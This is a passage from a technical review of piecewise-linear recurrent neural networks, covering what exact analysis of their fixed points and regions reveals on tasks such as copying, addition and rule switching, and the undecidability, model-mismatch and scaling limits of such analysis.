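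In sequential MNIST, the network reads a handwritten digit as 784 pixels, one at a time. Linear networks did well, and adding ReLUs improved performance modestly, up to an intermediate number of ReLUs. With 50 ReLUs, the network's state ended in a different group of similar regions for each digit. At the last step, a ReLU unit deviated from its usual on/off state for that digit about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

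The largest eigenvalue was close to 1 for every digit but differed slightly between digits. Over 784 steps, a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.003 grows about tenfold, while one with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 does not grow. Brenner and Koppe argue that these differences drive the digits apart, making them easier to separate. They found a similar pattern in networks that recognise ten spoken commands.

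### Copying a sequence after a delay

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each one of four kinds, and must reproduce them when a cue arrives 200 steps later. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, and the training set contained 1,000. Linear networks got 58 per cent of the symbols right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A single ReLU was often enough for perfect recall, and networks with three ReLUs averaged 92 per cent. When all 50 units had a ReLU, the average fell to 39 per cent.

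A ReLU unit that stays on behaves like a linear unit, so the fully nonlinear network could use the same solution as the sparse one, but training does not produce it. The loss curves of the fully nonlinear networks had frequent sudden jumps, which Brenner and Koppe attribute to bifurcations, and the activity of the trained networks spread over hundreds of regions.

To see how a network retains the sequence during the delay, Brenner and Koppe examined one with a single ReLU that made no errors on the test set. It used one region for storage and the other for recall. Without input, it settled into a cycle of exactly 100 steps. The network cannot be storing the sequence as a position on this cycle, because 100 positions could distinguish at most 100 sequences and the network reproduced all 200 in the test set.

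The memory must therefore lie in the transient, before the network settles, as Brenner and Koppe also conclude. The symbols determine where the state enters the transient, and what the network recalls depends on where the state is when the cue arrives. In the region that drives the transient, the largest eigenvalue was about 1.005, so a difference between states along the corresponding direction grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 200 steps. An auditor who listed only fixed points and cycles would find the 100-cycle but not the memory.

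This solution depends on the length of the delay. When Brenner and Koppe made the cue arrive after a random interval, the fixed-delay solution stopped working, and networks had to learn a different one. These networks still stayed in a single region while waiting, but passed through several during recall. The sequence of regions alone was enough to identify about 60 per cent of the symbols.

### Adding two marked numbers

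The addition task gives the network a long series of random numbers, two of which carry a marker. At the end, it has to output the sum of the marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe prove that no linear network can do this. If x(t) is the number at step t and m(t) is 1 for a marked step and 0 otherwise, the output of a linear network always has the form

y = Σₜ (αₜ x(t) + βₜ m(t)) + γ,

where the weights αₜ and βₜ depend on the step but not on the input. Suppose the number at step 10 rises by 0.1. If it is marked, the output should also rise by 0.1, so α₁₀ must be 1. If it is unmarked, the output should stay the same, so α₁₀ must be 0. It cannot be both. The trained linear networks had a mean squared error of 0.15. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as is usual in this task, always answering 1 gives an error of 0.17.

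One ReLU removes the obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues give an exact solution with two units:

z₂(t) = x(t) + m(t) − 1

z₁(t) = z₁(t−1) + max(0, z₂(t−1)).

If a number is marked, z₂ equals that number and the ReLU passes it to the running total z₁, but if it is unmarked, z₂ is at most zero and the ReLU blocks it. The ReLU therefore acts as a gate that opens at the border between its two regions. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 and the first and third are marked, z₂ takes the values 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the total ends at 0.8.

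The networks that Brenner and Koppe trained learned a less tidy solution, in which the output drifted steadily upwards during the whole sequence. A marked number briefly pushed the state into another region, and the state then returned to a higher path with the same slope. Many training runs with one ReLU failed to learn the task, but the successful ones reduced the error by orders of magnitude. The best single network had a ReLU on every unit. In such networks, many units often stayed far from zero, where they behave like linear units.

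The proof covers every network whose output is a linear function of its input, no matter how many layers it has. Brenner and Koppe also report an error of about 0.001 for S4, a multi-layer state-space model, after removing all its nonlinear activation functions. They attribute this to its multi-layer structure, but stacking linear layers gives another linear function, so the model must have contained some other nonlinear operation or been given an easier version of the task.

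### Switching between rules

In one task, a cue at the start selects one of two rules, and 100 noisy numbers follow. The network has to report the sign of their sum under one rule and the opposite sign under the other. Linear networks stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, because they cannot reverse the weights of the later numbers in response to the cue.

Two units can output exactly the sum of the numbers under the first rule and its negative under the second, provided that the total always stays between −10 and 10. The cue sets a ReLU unit u to 10 under the first rule and −10 under the second, and u then adds the numbers to that value. A linear unit v receives 2 max(0, u), and after one final step without input the network outputs v − u − 10. If the numbers add up to 3, the first rule gives u = 13, v = 26 and an output of 3. The second gives u = −7, v = 0 and an output of −3.

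Brenner and Koppe trained a network with one linear and one ReLU unit, which reached up to 96 per cent accuracy. It also used a separate region for each rule, with the ReLU unit positive under the first rule and mostly negative under the second. They call this routing because the rule determines which linear update processes the numbers.

The next analysis used data from a rat that had to respond to a sound according to either its side or its pitch. Under the side rule, left meant "go" and right meant "no-go". Under the pitch rule, low meant "go" and high meant "no-go". The evidence on whether a network needs a ReLU to solve this task is contradictory. The paper's main text reports that linear networks stayed at chance, while its appendix reports that linear networks with three units often solved the task perfectly.

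Simple algebra supports neither statement. A linear network with a linear readout gives each cue a score and answers "go" if the total exceeds a threshold. Four cases conflict:

| Rule | Sound | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| side | left, high | go |
| pitch | right, low | go |
| side | right, low | no-go |
| pitch | left, high | no-go |

The two "go" cases contain the same six cues as the two "no-go" cases, so their scores have the same sum. The network therefore cannot put both "go" cases above the threshold and both "no-go" cases below it, unless it uses differences in timing between trials. But it can get most other cases right. When Brenner and Koppe trained networks to reproduce both the rat's nerve-cell activity and the decisions, the linear ones reached about 87 per cent accuracy, answering "go" to every left or low sound regardless of the rule.

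In networks of this kind with more than 99 per cent accuracy, 97 per cent of the trials with both cues fell into regions that belonged to only one rule, compared with 32 per cent in unsuccessful networks. Routing by region is therefore correlated with success, but this does not show that routing causes it.

### Eleven tasks in one network

A network that learns several tasks can reuse the same regions or use separate regions for each. Brenner and Koppe adapted eleven tasks from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024). Several come in pairs, such as responding towards a remembered direction or away from it. Networks trained on the larger original suite reuse structures, such as an arrangement of fixed points, for more than one task. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes these structures as dynamical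 motifs.

Linear networks solved two of the eleven tasks. One ReLU brought large gains on nearly all the others, since a single border can separate the "towards" and "away" versions of several tasks at once. The best number of ReLUs, out of 64 units, depended on the amount of training data:

| Training examples per task | Best-performing networks |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 8 ReLUs |
| 50 | 4 to 16 ReLUs |
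| 500 | ReLUs on all units |

With 500 examples, networks with two to eight ReLUs remained competitive. Brenner and Koppe suggest that having few regions forces a network to share computations between tasks, which helps when data are scarce. To support this, they compared how often each pair of tasks used the same regions. Related tasks overlapped in networks with four or eight ReLUs, in a similar pattern across five training runs, but the overlap almost disappeared with 64 ReLUs.

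This last finding is weaker than it looks, because the measure treats two regions as completely different even if only one of the 64 units differs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible regions, so two tasks could use nearly identical dynamics and still rarely share one.

### From commands to actions

SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk around right", which the network must translate into sequences of actions. Brenner and Koppe used one AL-RNN as an encoder to read the command and another as a decoder to produce the actions, each with 128 units. When both networks were linear, they got 20 to 30 per cent of the sequences right. With 32 ReLUs in each, accuracy exceeded 99.9 per cent.

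The decoder needed nonlinearity more than the encoder did. Networks with a linear encoder reached up to 99 per cent when the decoder had 64 ReLUs, but those with a linear decoder stayed below 80 per cent with any encoder. The decoder receives no input after its starting state, so its own dynamics must produce every change of action.

The clearest structure appeared in a decoder with only four ReLUs. Commands containing "and" started the decoder in different regions from commands containing "after", which reverses the order of the actions. One ReLU unit typically switched on just before the decoder moved from one part of a command to the next. However, this decoder worked well only with an encoder that had a ReLU on all 128 units, giving the encoder up to 2¹²⁸ regions. The decoder was interpretable partly because the encoder had already sorted the commands.

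### What an analysable network costs

Brenner and Koppe compared AL-RNNs with LSTMs and GRUs on four tasks:

| Network | Addition, squared error | Copy | Sequential MNIST | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL-RNN | 0.0003 | 92% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| LSTM | 0.0009 | 54% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| GRU | 0.0006 | 69% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The AL-RNN did visibly worse only on sequential MNIST, where the LSTM classified about 30 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. On the addition task, the errors of the LSTM and GRU varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. The AL-RNN performed best by a wide margin on the copy task.

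The AL-RNN's lead on the copy task may come as much from its training penalty, which was designed for long memory, as from its small number of ReLUs. Even linear AL-RNNs did about as well as the LSTM on this task. In the earlier study by Schmidt and colleagues, networks trained with this penalty beat LSTMs on three long-memory tasks although all their units had ReLUs, and the same networks did much worse with a standard penalty. Brenner and Koppe also do not report the sizes of the LSTMs and GRUs or how they tuned them.

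Replacing the ReLU with other nonlinearities in the same design is a fairer test of the ReLU itself. With three nonlinear units, the ReLU reached 92 per cent on the copy task and an error of 0.0003 on addition. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, reached 96 per cent and 0.0002, so giving up smoothness worsened performance only slightly here. Tanh was slightly worse than the ReLU on copying, at 90 per cent, but its addition error was three times as large, at 0.0009.

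Limiting the number of ReLUs can reduce performance more, as it did on the eleven tasks with 500 examples each and on SCAN, where one to four ReLUs in both halves were not enough. In the flip-flop experiments of Tamura and Tanaka, directly trained networks generally made fewer errors as P increased, but visited more regions. Some of the accuracy figures also come from networks that are not easy to analyse. Three ReLUs give eight regions, but the 50 ReLUs in the digit networks allow about 10¹⁵, and the 32 in each half of the best SCAN model allow about 4 billion in that half.

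Training can fail to find a small network that would work, as Tamura and Tanaka's reductions showed. Brenner and Koppe's curves therefore show how many ReLUs ordinary training needs, which may be more than the task requires. They have a proof only for P = 0 on the addition task.

The Max Planck Society overstated these results in its press release *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026), announcing that partly nonlinear models outperform both linear and fully nonlinear ones, especially where context matters. On the rule-switching task with noisy numbers, sparse and fully nonlinear networks both reached about 95 per cent. There was an advantage on the eleven tasks, but it depended on having little data.

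The narrower claim that a little nonlinear recurrence is useful is better supported. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* proves that nonlinear recurrent networks can express more than linear ones. In *Nonlinear RNNs as a Compute Shortcut for Time Series Foundation Models*, Zolyomi, Stap and colleagues added a single nonlinear recurrent layer to forecasting models with 1 million to 80 million parameters and improved their accuracy at all five sizes they tried. But that layer was an LSTM variant, whose fixed points cannot be found by solving linear equations.

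### Described and tested mechanisms

The eigenvalues and regions in these studies are exact, but words like "gate" and "routing" are interpretations. Brenner and Koppe chose them by comparing the regions with events in the task, such as the arrival of a marked number. Another analyst might describe the same matrices differently, and the calculation would not show which description is better.

Intervening on a trained network could test whether it uses its ReLUs in the way Brenner and Koppe describe. If the ReLU unit in an addition network is a gate, holding it in its usual region when a marked number arrives should remove that number from the sum. If a ReLU unit selects the rule, changing its sign after the cue should reverse the answer. Brenner and Koppe report no experiments of this kind. Instead, they changed P and trained again. This tests whether a task needs nonlinearity, and the results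 are convincing for addition and rule switching, but it doesn't show how a particular network uses its ReLUs. Their accounts of the transient memory in the copy task, the groups of regions for digits and the separation of "and" from "after" are also descriptions, with no reported intervention to test them.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied GRUs, which have no linear regions to analyse, on a task much like copying. The researchers proposed that small GRUs store each symbol at a scale that depends on its position, so that the stored sequence has layers like an onion. They then trained interventions that used these scales to replace individual symbols in the network's memory. The results indicated that GRUs with 48 or 64 units had only this layered code, while those with 128 or more also stored each position in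 its own linear subspace. A mechanism confirmed in a small network may therefore be only part of the explanation for a larger one.

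## What an exact analysis leaves unsettled

An exact analysis gives a network's fixed points, its cycles up to some length, and at least part of its basin boundaries. It leaves open whether the network will ever reach a dangerous state, whether it resembles the system it imitates, whether a second training run would produce the same mechanism, and what the states mean.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

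For piecewise-linear maps, it is undecidable whether a trajectory from a given start ever enters a given region, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every map and every start. Running the network long enough will show an entry if there is one, but otherwise the run never ends, and an auditor cannot tell whether to keep waiting.

The proofs build a computer inside the map. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that such a map needs only two variables to carry out any computation. The easiest computer to build is a two-counter machine, which follows a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. Because the counters have no upper limit, they can encode the whole memory of an ordinary computer. No algorithm can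 tell for every program on such a machine whether it will ever stop.

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, represent each counter as a number that halves when the counter goes up by 1 and doubles when it goes down by 1. In a simplified version of their encoding, a counter value of w becomes 2^−w, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.125. The counter is zero if the number is above 0.75. Adding twice the line number to the first variable records the current line as well.

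The following program moves the contents of the first counter to the second:

- Line 0: if the first counter is zero, go to line 3.
- Line 1: subtract 1 from the first counter.
- Line 2: add 1 to the second counter and go to line 0.
- Line 3: stop.

If the counters start at 2 and 0, the state starts at (0.25, 1) and moves through (2.25, 1), (4.5, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 0.5), (5, 0.5) and (1, 0.25) to (7, 0.25). Each program line has a separate box in the plane for each combination of zero and nonzero counters, and inside a box the update is linear plus a constant. The program stops exactly when the first variable exceeds 6. No algorithm can always determine whether a trajectory gets there, because it could then also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

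*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) builds such a computer from ReLUs. The network has six hidden layers and three variables, which hold the line number and the two counters as ordinary whole numbers. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The paper also describes a version with more variables and a single wide hidden layer, which has the form of a shallow PLRNN with A set to zero.

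It is harder to prove that a question about all starting states is undecidable, because the proof must also account for states that do not encode any step of a program. But Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm can always tell whether every trajectory of z(t+1) = clip(A z(t)) converges to zero. The one-bit memory is a system of this form. Korda points out in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) that the result extends to linear systems with a ReLU controller, because two ReLUs can reproduce clip.

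| Question about a continuous piecewise-linear map | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Where are the fixed points and the cycles of a given length? | Yes |
| Can a trajectory reach a given region within a given number of steps? | Yes |
| Do all trajectories converge to one fixed point (one variable)? | Yes |
| The same question with two variables | Blondel and colleagues left this open |
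| The same question with three variables | No |
| Does a given start ever lead to a given region (two or more variables)? | No |

### A complete catalogue can still mislead

For clipped networks, Blondel and colleagues describe two searches. The first stops if all trajectories converge to zero and small disturbances stay small. It computes where the whole box of possible states has moved after one step, two steps and so on, until the result fits inside the region where nothing is clipped. The second looks for cycles of every length in turn and stops if it finds one away from zero. (A fixed point counts as a cycle of length 1.)

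If every network that fails the first test had such a cycle, running both searches side by side would always give an answer. No algorithm can always give an answer, so for some networks neither search ever stops. The problem remains undecidable when all eigenvalues at zero are 0, so the same argument applies to those networks. At least one of them therefore has a stable fixed point at zero, no other fixed points and no cycles of any length, yet some of its trajectories never converge to zero. Even a complete and exact list of its fixed points and cycles would not reveal those trajectories.

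Testing has a similar problem. Blondel and colleagues show that, for any computable function f(n), such as 2^n, there are infinitely many n for which some network of n units reaches zero from every starting state but takes more than f(n) steps from at least one of them. A tester therefore has no general formula in n for a run long enough for every such network.

### How much undecidability matters in practice

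An undecidability result rules out an algorithm that works for every network. But an auditor usually has only one network, and proving what it does may be easy, as it was for the one-unit examples in earlier sections. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) describes a method that automatically proved about 300 of 1,000 generated systems bounded. These systems had at most four regions and four variables, and the researchers had chosen weights that made stability more likely. The rest may be unbounded, or they may be bounded but too hard for the method to prove so.

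A common way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls along every trajectory, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking a proposed Lyapunov function built from ReLUs is co-NP-complete for smooth systems. The check always ends, but no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

An auditor can also limit the number of steps. Whether a network can reach a dangerous state within 1,000 steps, for example, is decidable because there are only finitely many sequences of regions to check. Schilling and Zimmermann report that the problem is NP-complete for a single pass through a ReLU network.

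The constructions in the proofs are also delicate. In the encoding above, the counter values 60 and 61 differ by less than 10^−18, so a tiny disturbance would corrupt the program. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) studies how infinitesimal disturbances affect the computing power of such systems. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) uses a related definition, in which a system is robust if every state it can reach under arbitrarily small noise can also be reached without noise.

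For robust systems, reachability is decidable. One search runs the system without noise and stops if it reaches the target. The other tries smaller and smaller levels of noise and stops if it finds one at which the system cannot reach the target. One of the two must eventually stop. The computation may still be too large to carry out. Blanc proves that under additional conditions the problem is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

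For safety, it is arguably better to ask the question with noise included. A controller is unsafe if arbitrarily small noise can push it into a dangerous state, even if it would never reach that state without noise.

Digital hardware removes undecidability in principle, because it has finitely many states and every trajectory must eventually repeat. This helps little in practice, because even three 64-bit numbers already have 2^192 combinations, or about 6 × 10^57.

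Choosing another design may not help either. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves a similar result for smooth systems. Löfberg's *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves one for model predictive control, a standard industrial method that chooses each action by optimising over a short forecast. The problem remains undecidable even with a one-step forecast, three state variables and six inputs.

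### When a fitted network differs from the real system

Even if an auditor can answer every question about a network, the answers may be wrong about the system that the network imitates. Suppose that the real system is the one-bit memory z(t+1) = clip(2z(t)), with attractors at −1 and 1, but all the recordings start from positive states. The network

z(t+1) = clip(2|z(t)|)

fits these recordings perfectly, since the two updates agree whenever z is positive. But this network sends every negative state to the positive side, so its only attractor is 1. An exact analysis would correctly conclude that the network has no other attractor, and a researcher who applied this to the real system would be wrong.

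*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for systems with several attractors. If a class of models is flexible enough to include every smooth system, infinitely many of its members match the data from one basin perfectly but are wrong about another.

Three common kinds of model were each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin of a Duffing oscillator with two resting states. None generalised properly to the other basin. More data from the first basin did not help, but adding data from the second quickly did.

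The theorem shows only that wrong models exist, but Göring and colleagues found that training also favours them. With the small initial weights that researchers normally use, shallow PLRNNs start with a single attractor. Larger initial weights can create more attractors, but they make the networks almost impossible to train. When Göring and colleagues took 20 models that were already correct in both basins and continued training them on data from only one, the error in the other basin rose about twentyfold.

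Knowing the form of the equations can solve this problem. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, recovered both basins of the Duffing oscillator from data in only one of them, as long as the list contained the right terms. Without the cubic term, the recovered equations were correct only near the data, at best.

Unmeasured variables cause a different error. Take a recorded unit x and an unrecorded unit y, with

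x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.99 y(t).

After a few steps, x declines by about 1 per cent per step, so a researcher who sees only x would fit x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t). From this model, the researcher might conclude that x has a long memory, but the memory is in y. Pushing x would reveal the mistake, because half of the disturbance disappears at each step in the real system, while in the model it takes about 100 steps to fall to 37 per cent.

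Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that recording only part of a circuit can lead researchers to mistake its mechanism. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for very sparse recordings, even in an idealised case where the researcher knows how each recorded cell contributes to the shared dynamics.

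### Good predictions with the wrong dynamics

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested whether a model that tracks hidden variables also learns the rules those variables follow. They used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard model of a nerve cell in which three hidden variables, called gates, control the flow of current. The training data contained only current and voltage. After training, they fitted a formula that estimates the gates from the model's state and the voltage.

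When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the estimates of the fastest gate had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the model's implied rate of change for this gate agreed poorly with the true equations, partly because a small error in a fast variable produces a large error in its rate. An error of 0.01 in the estimate contributes an error of 0.1 per millisecond to the rate if the gate's time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 per millisecond if it is 5 milliseconds. Fixed points depend on the rates, so accurate estimates of the hidden variables do not guarantee accurate fixed points.

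Transfer to new conditions was also uneven. The models with three internal variables estimated the gates with an average R² of 0.995 for familiar kinds of stimulation but only 0.38 for new kinds. With six internal variables, the average R² for new kinds rose to 0.84.

Information about a system's structure can help a model learn the correct interactions. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares models of a simulated zebrafish. A model without structural constraints failed to learn how one group of cells drives another, and instead relied on false interactions within the second group. Another model was given the possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths, and recovered the correct pattern.

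Interventions can also help. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data that include interventions determine the hidden dynamics up to an affine map, which can stretch, rotate and shift the axes. Such a map moves the fixed points but preserves their number and eigenvalues, so a catalogue of the fixed points would still be informative.

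### A test against known fixed points

In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fitted model recovers known fixed points. They started with a network that had learned to remember a direction and respond towards it, and whose fixed points other researchers had described. The method used 2,880 segments of the original network's activity to infer the weights of new networks with an R² of 0.94. A numerical search found fixed points in the new networks that looked much like the original ones, including an approximate ring for the remembered directions.

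This is encouraging but limited evidence. Jamkhandi and colleagues compared the arrangements in plots but did not report how many fixed points matched or how far apart they were. JEDI also produces separate weights for each segment, so the plots combine fixed points from many networks. The original network has one set of weights and receives the same input for every direction during the memory phase, so its ring exists in a single state space. The plots do not show that any one inferred network has a complete ring.

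They then applied JEDI to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. The stable fixed points formed clusters by reach direction, and the recorded trajectories ended near them. Nobody knows the true fixed points of a monkey's motor cortex, so this result cannot be checked in the same way. The researchers warn that partial recordings may have led to the wrong mechanism.

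These problems disappear when the auditor wants to understand the network itself, because a fixed point that was not in the training data is then a real property of the network. But if the auditor wants to know how a controller behaves together with a machine, the calculation also needs a model of the machine, and that model can be wrong.

### The same task, different networks

An analysis of one network may not apply to another that learned the same task. Ordinary training tends to produce similar fixed points, as the 2019 study of large populations of networks showed, but later work found alternative solutions, so the task alone does not determine the mechanism.

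*Measuring and controlling solution degeneracy across task-trained recurrent neural networks* (Huang et al., 2024) found that agreement between separately trained networks also depends on the task. As tasks became more complex, the networks' dynamics became more alike but their weights less so.

Networks with different weights can compute the same thing. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming connections and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activity without changing what the network computes. The fixed points move because the scale of one axis has changed, but their number and eigenvalues stay the same. Comparing fixed points and their stability is therefore more informative than comparing weights.

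Other differences matter more. Jamkhandi and colleagues fitted networks with low-rank connections and networks with unrestricted connections to simulated activity, and both reproduced it accurately. In a related test with oscillating inputs, the eigenvalues of the low-rank networks reflected the frequency of the input, but those of networks with a standard unrestricted initialisation did not. A good fit was therefore not enough to determine the eigenvalues, and the restriction on rank influenced them.

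Agreement between a few training runs is also limited evidence. If one run in seven produced a different mechanism, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that it appeared in none of 20 independent runs. Runs can also agree on a false result. In the Hodgkin–Huxley study, five models with three internal variables had almost identical prediction errors, and they reproducibly combined accurate gate estimates with inaccurate dynamics.

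An auditor can avoid this problem by analysing the deployed network itself, but a neuroscientist cannot, because a brain may use a mechanism that ordinary training rarely finds. Even if several networks have the same fixed points, this only suggests a hypothesis about the brain, which experiments still have to test.

### What a fixed point stands for

The one-bit memory has attractors at −1 and 1, but its recurrent weights do not show whether these represent an open and a closed door or an approved and a rejected loan. That depends on how the network is connected to the outside world.

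If the output has a known meaning, an auditor can label each fixed point by calculating the output there. This works well for the line attractor in the sentiment networks, because position along the line determines how positive the output is. It works less well for the intent-detection networks, which had fewer attractors than intents. It may not work at all for a state that affects the output only many steps later.

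An auditor who wants to know whether a network treats two groups of patients differently would need data that identify the groups, because group membership cannot be calculated from the weights alone. With these data, the auditor could check whether patients from different groups end up in different basins. The exact boundary between the basins would then help to explain any difference.

This problem is part of a wider dispute about interpretable models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on explanations added after training. Such an explanation is often a simpler model that imitates the original. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, and wherever it differs, it explains the decision incorrectly.

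The linearised LSTM from the sentiment study is an explanation of this kind, and its errors accumulated over many steps. Each matrix in a PLRNN, however, is the network's actual update within its region. In this respect, piecewise-linear networks meet Rudin's demand for a faithful account.

Piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks (PLRNNs) can be analysed exactly, but this does not automatically meet the demand for a readable model. One of Rudin's examples of a readable model is a short list of rules about a person's age and criminal record, inputs that already have a meaning. The units of a PLRNN have no meaning until a researcher assigns one, so labels such as "gate" or "Q-wave region" are themselves explanations added after training.

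Readable models do not always help people find mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that predicted the prices of flats. People who saw the inner workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's inner workings also made people worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A computer that checks every region for fixed points does not have this problem, but a person must still decide which fixed points are dangerous.

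Rudin also disputed the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for data whose features already have a clear meaning. But individual pixels in an image or samples in a sound recording have little meaning. In Brenner and Koppe's speech networks, a nonlinear encoder processed the sound first, and the exact analysis does not cover that encoder.

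## Large and strongly nonlinear models

Language models are larger than the networks in the earlier sections, and most use smooth nonlinearities, so they have no linear regions to solve. Their input also changes at every step. These problems need different remedies, and only some get worse as the network grows.

### Too many regions, or none

A computer can check the million or so regions of a network with 20 ReLUs, but a network with 4,096 ReLUs could have 2^4096 regions, or about 10^1233, too many for any computer to list. Counting the regions a trained network visits does not show whether the others contain attractors, so the problem remains even if, as is usually argued, trained networks visit only a few regions, as the AL-RNN with ten ReLUs did.

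Most language models have no linear regions at all. Their gates and attention layers use smooth functions such as the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An analyst could replace each curve with short straight pieces, but even a close approximation can have different attractors. For example, the update

z(t+1) = 1.001 tanh(z(t))

has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at about −0.055 and 0.055, so it can store one bit. Suppose an analyst replaces tanh with straight lines between its values at multiples of 0.1. The new update never differs from the old one by more than 0.001. But its slope around 0 is 0.998, so 0 is now stable, the other two fixed points have disappeared, and the network can no longer store the bit. Finer pieces would solve the problem here, but the analyst does not know in advance how fine they must be, and each extra piece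 adds more regions.

Attention also makes it harder to prove that a network settles. In a PLRNN, the norms of the weight matrices limit how much a step can increase the distance between two states. Pethick (2026) points out in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* that ordinary dot-product attention has no such limit that holds for all inputs. A limit exists if the inputs stay within known bounds, but it may be too large to prove anything useful.

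### Inputs that keep changing

A fixed point is defined for one constant input. For example, the update z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + s has its fixed point at 2s. If the inputs are 1, −3 and 0.5, the state moves toward 2, then −6, then 1, and reaches none of them. A language model reading text is in the same situation, because each step brings a new token (a word or part of a word).

A network that is stable under each constant input can still be unstable when the inputs change. Suppose one token makes a network multiply its state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another token by the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). The only eigenvalue of each matrix is 0.5, so the state decays to zero if either token repeats forever. But if the two tokens alternate, the state grows about 4.5-fold every two steps.

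One can remove the changing input by making it part of the state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) similarly describes text generation as a discrete-time dynamical system. When a model generates text, its output becomes its next input, so the state can include the text so far. For a text that someone else wrote, the state can include all the remaining tokens, with each step removing the first.

Adding the remaining tokens or the generated text to the state formally removes the outside input, but it doesn't make the system easier to understand. If the state contains the remaining tokens, a fixed point requires a text that repeats one token forever, so the only fixed points are those the network already had under constant input. If the state contains all the text generated so far, it gets longer at every step and can never return to an earlier value, so the enlarged system has no fixed points or cycles.

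### Stable networks that amplify

Eigenvalues describe what happens to a disturbance eventually, and it can grow a great deal first. Take a network that multiplies its state by the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every state decays to zero in the end. But a network that starts at (0, 1) is at

(10t × 0.9^(t−1), 0.9^t)

after t steps. Its distance from zero rises to about 39 after nine or ten steps and takes 63 steps to fall below 1 again.

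This cannot happen if the matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, because such a matrix never stretches a vector by more than its largest eigenvalue. All other matrices are called non-normal. The operator norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, is a simple warning sign. Here it is about 10.1.

If this matrix describes a larger network near a fixed point and the basin boundary is 20 units away along the first axis, a push of 1 unit along the second axis can take the state across it. A list of fixed points and eigenvalues would not show this. An auditor would also need the operator norm, the growth over several steps, or the location of the boundary.

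### The Continuous Thought Machine

All of these issues come up in a 2026 study of the Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model is an image classifier with a recurrent core. An ordinary image network turns the picture into 196 feature vectors, and the core then runs for 50 steps, called ticks. At each tick, the core weights the features by attention, updates its 4,096 neurons, and updates a memory of how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together. The output layer computes the prediction from this memory.

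Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed the official version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This model classified 72 per cent of a test sample correctly. Its memory changes at every tick, even though the picture stays the same, so there is no single update to analyse. Hannagan therefore froze the memory and the recent history at a given tick and iterated the remaining map. The iteration converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases.

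At these fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so all the fixed points are attracting. The median operator norm was 3.2, and the highest was 74. As in the two-by-two example, the maps amplify some disturbances before shrinking them.

Hannagan looked for other attractors by restarting the maps 3,456 times, from random states and from states that belonged to other images. Every run ended at the fixed point already found. But the restarts covered 64 images at three ticks each, so each map had only 18. If a second basin contained a tenth of one map's starting states, 18 independent restarts would miss it 15 per cent of the time.

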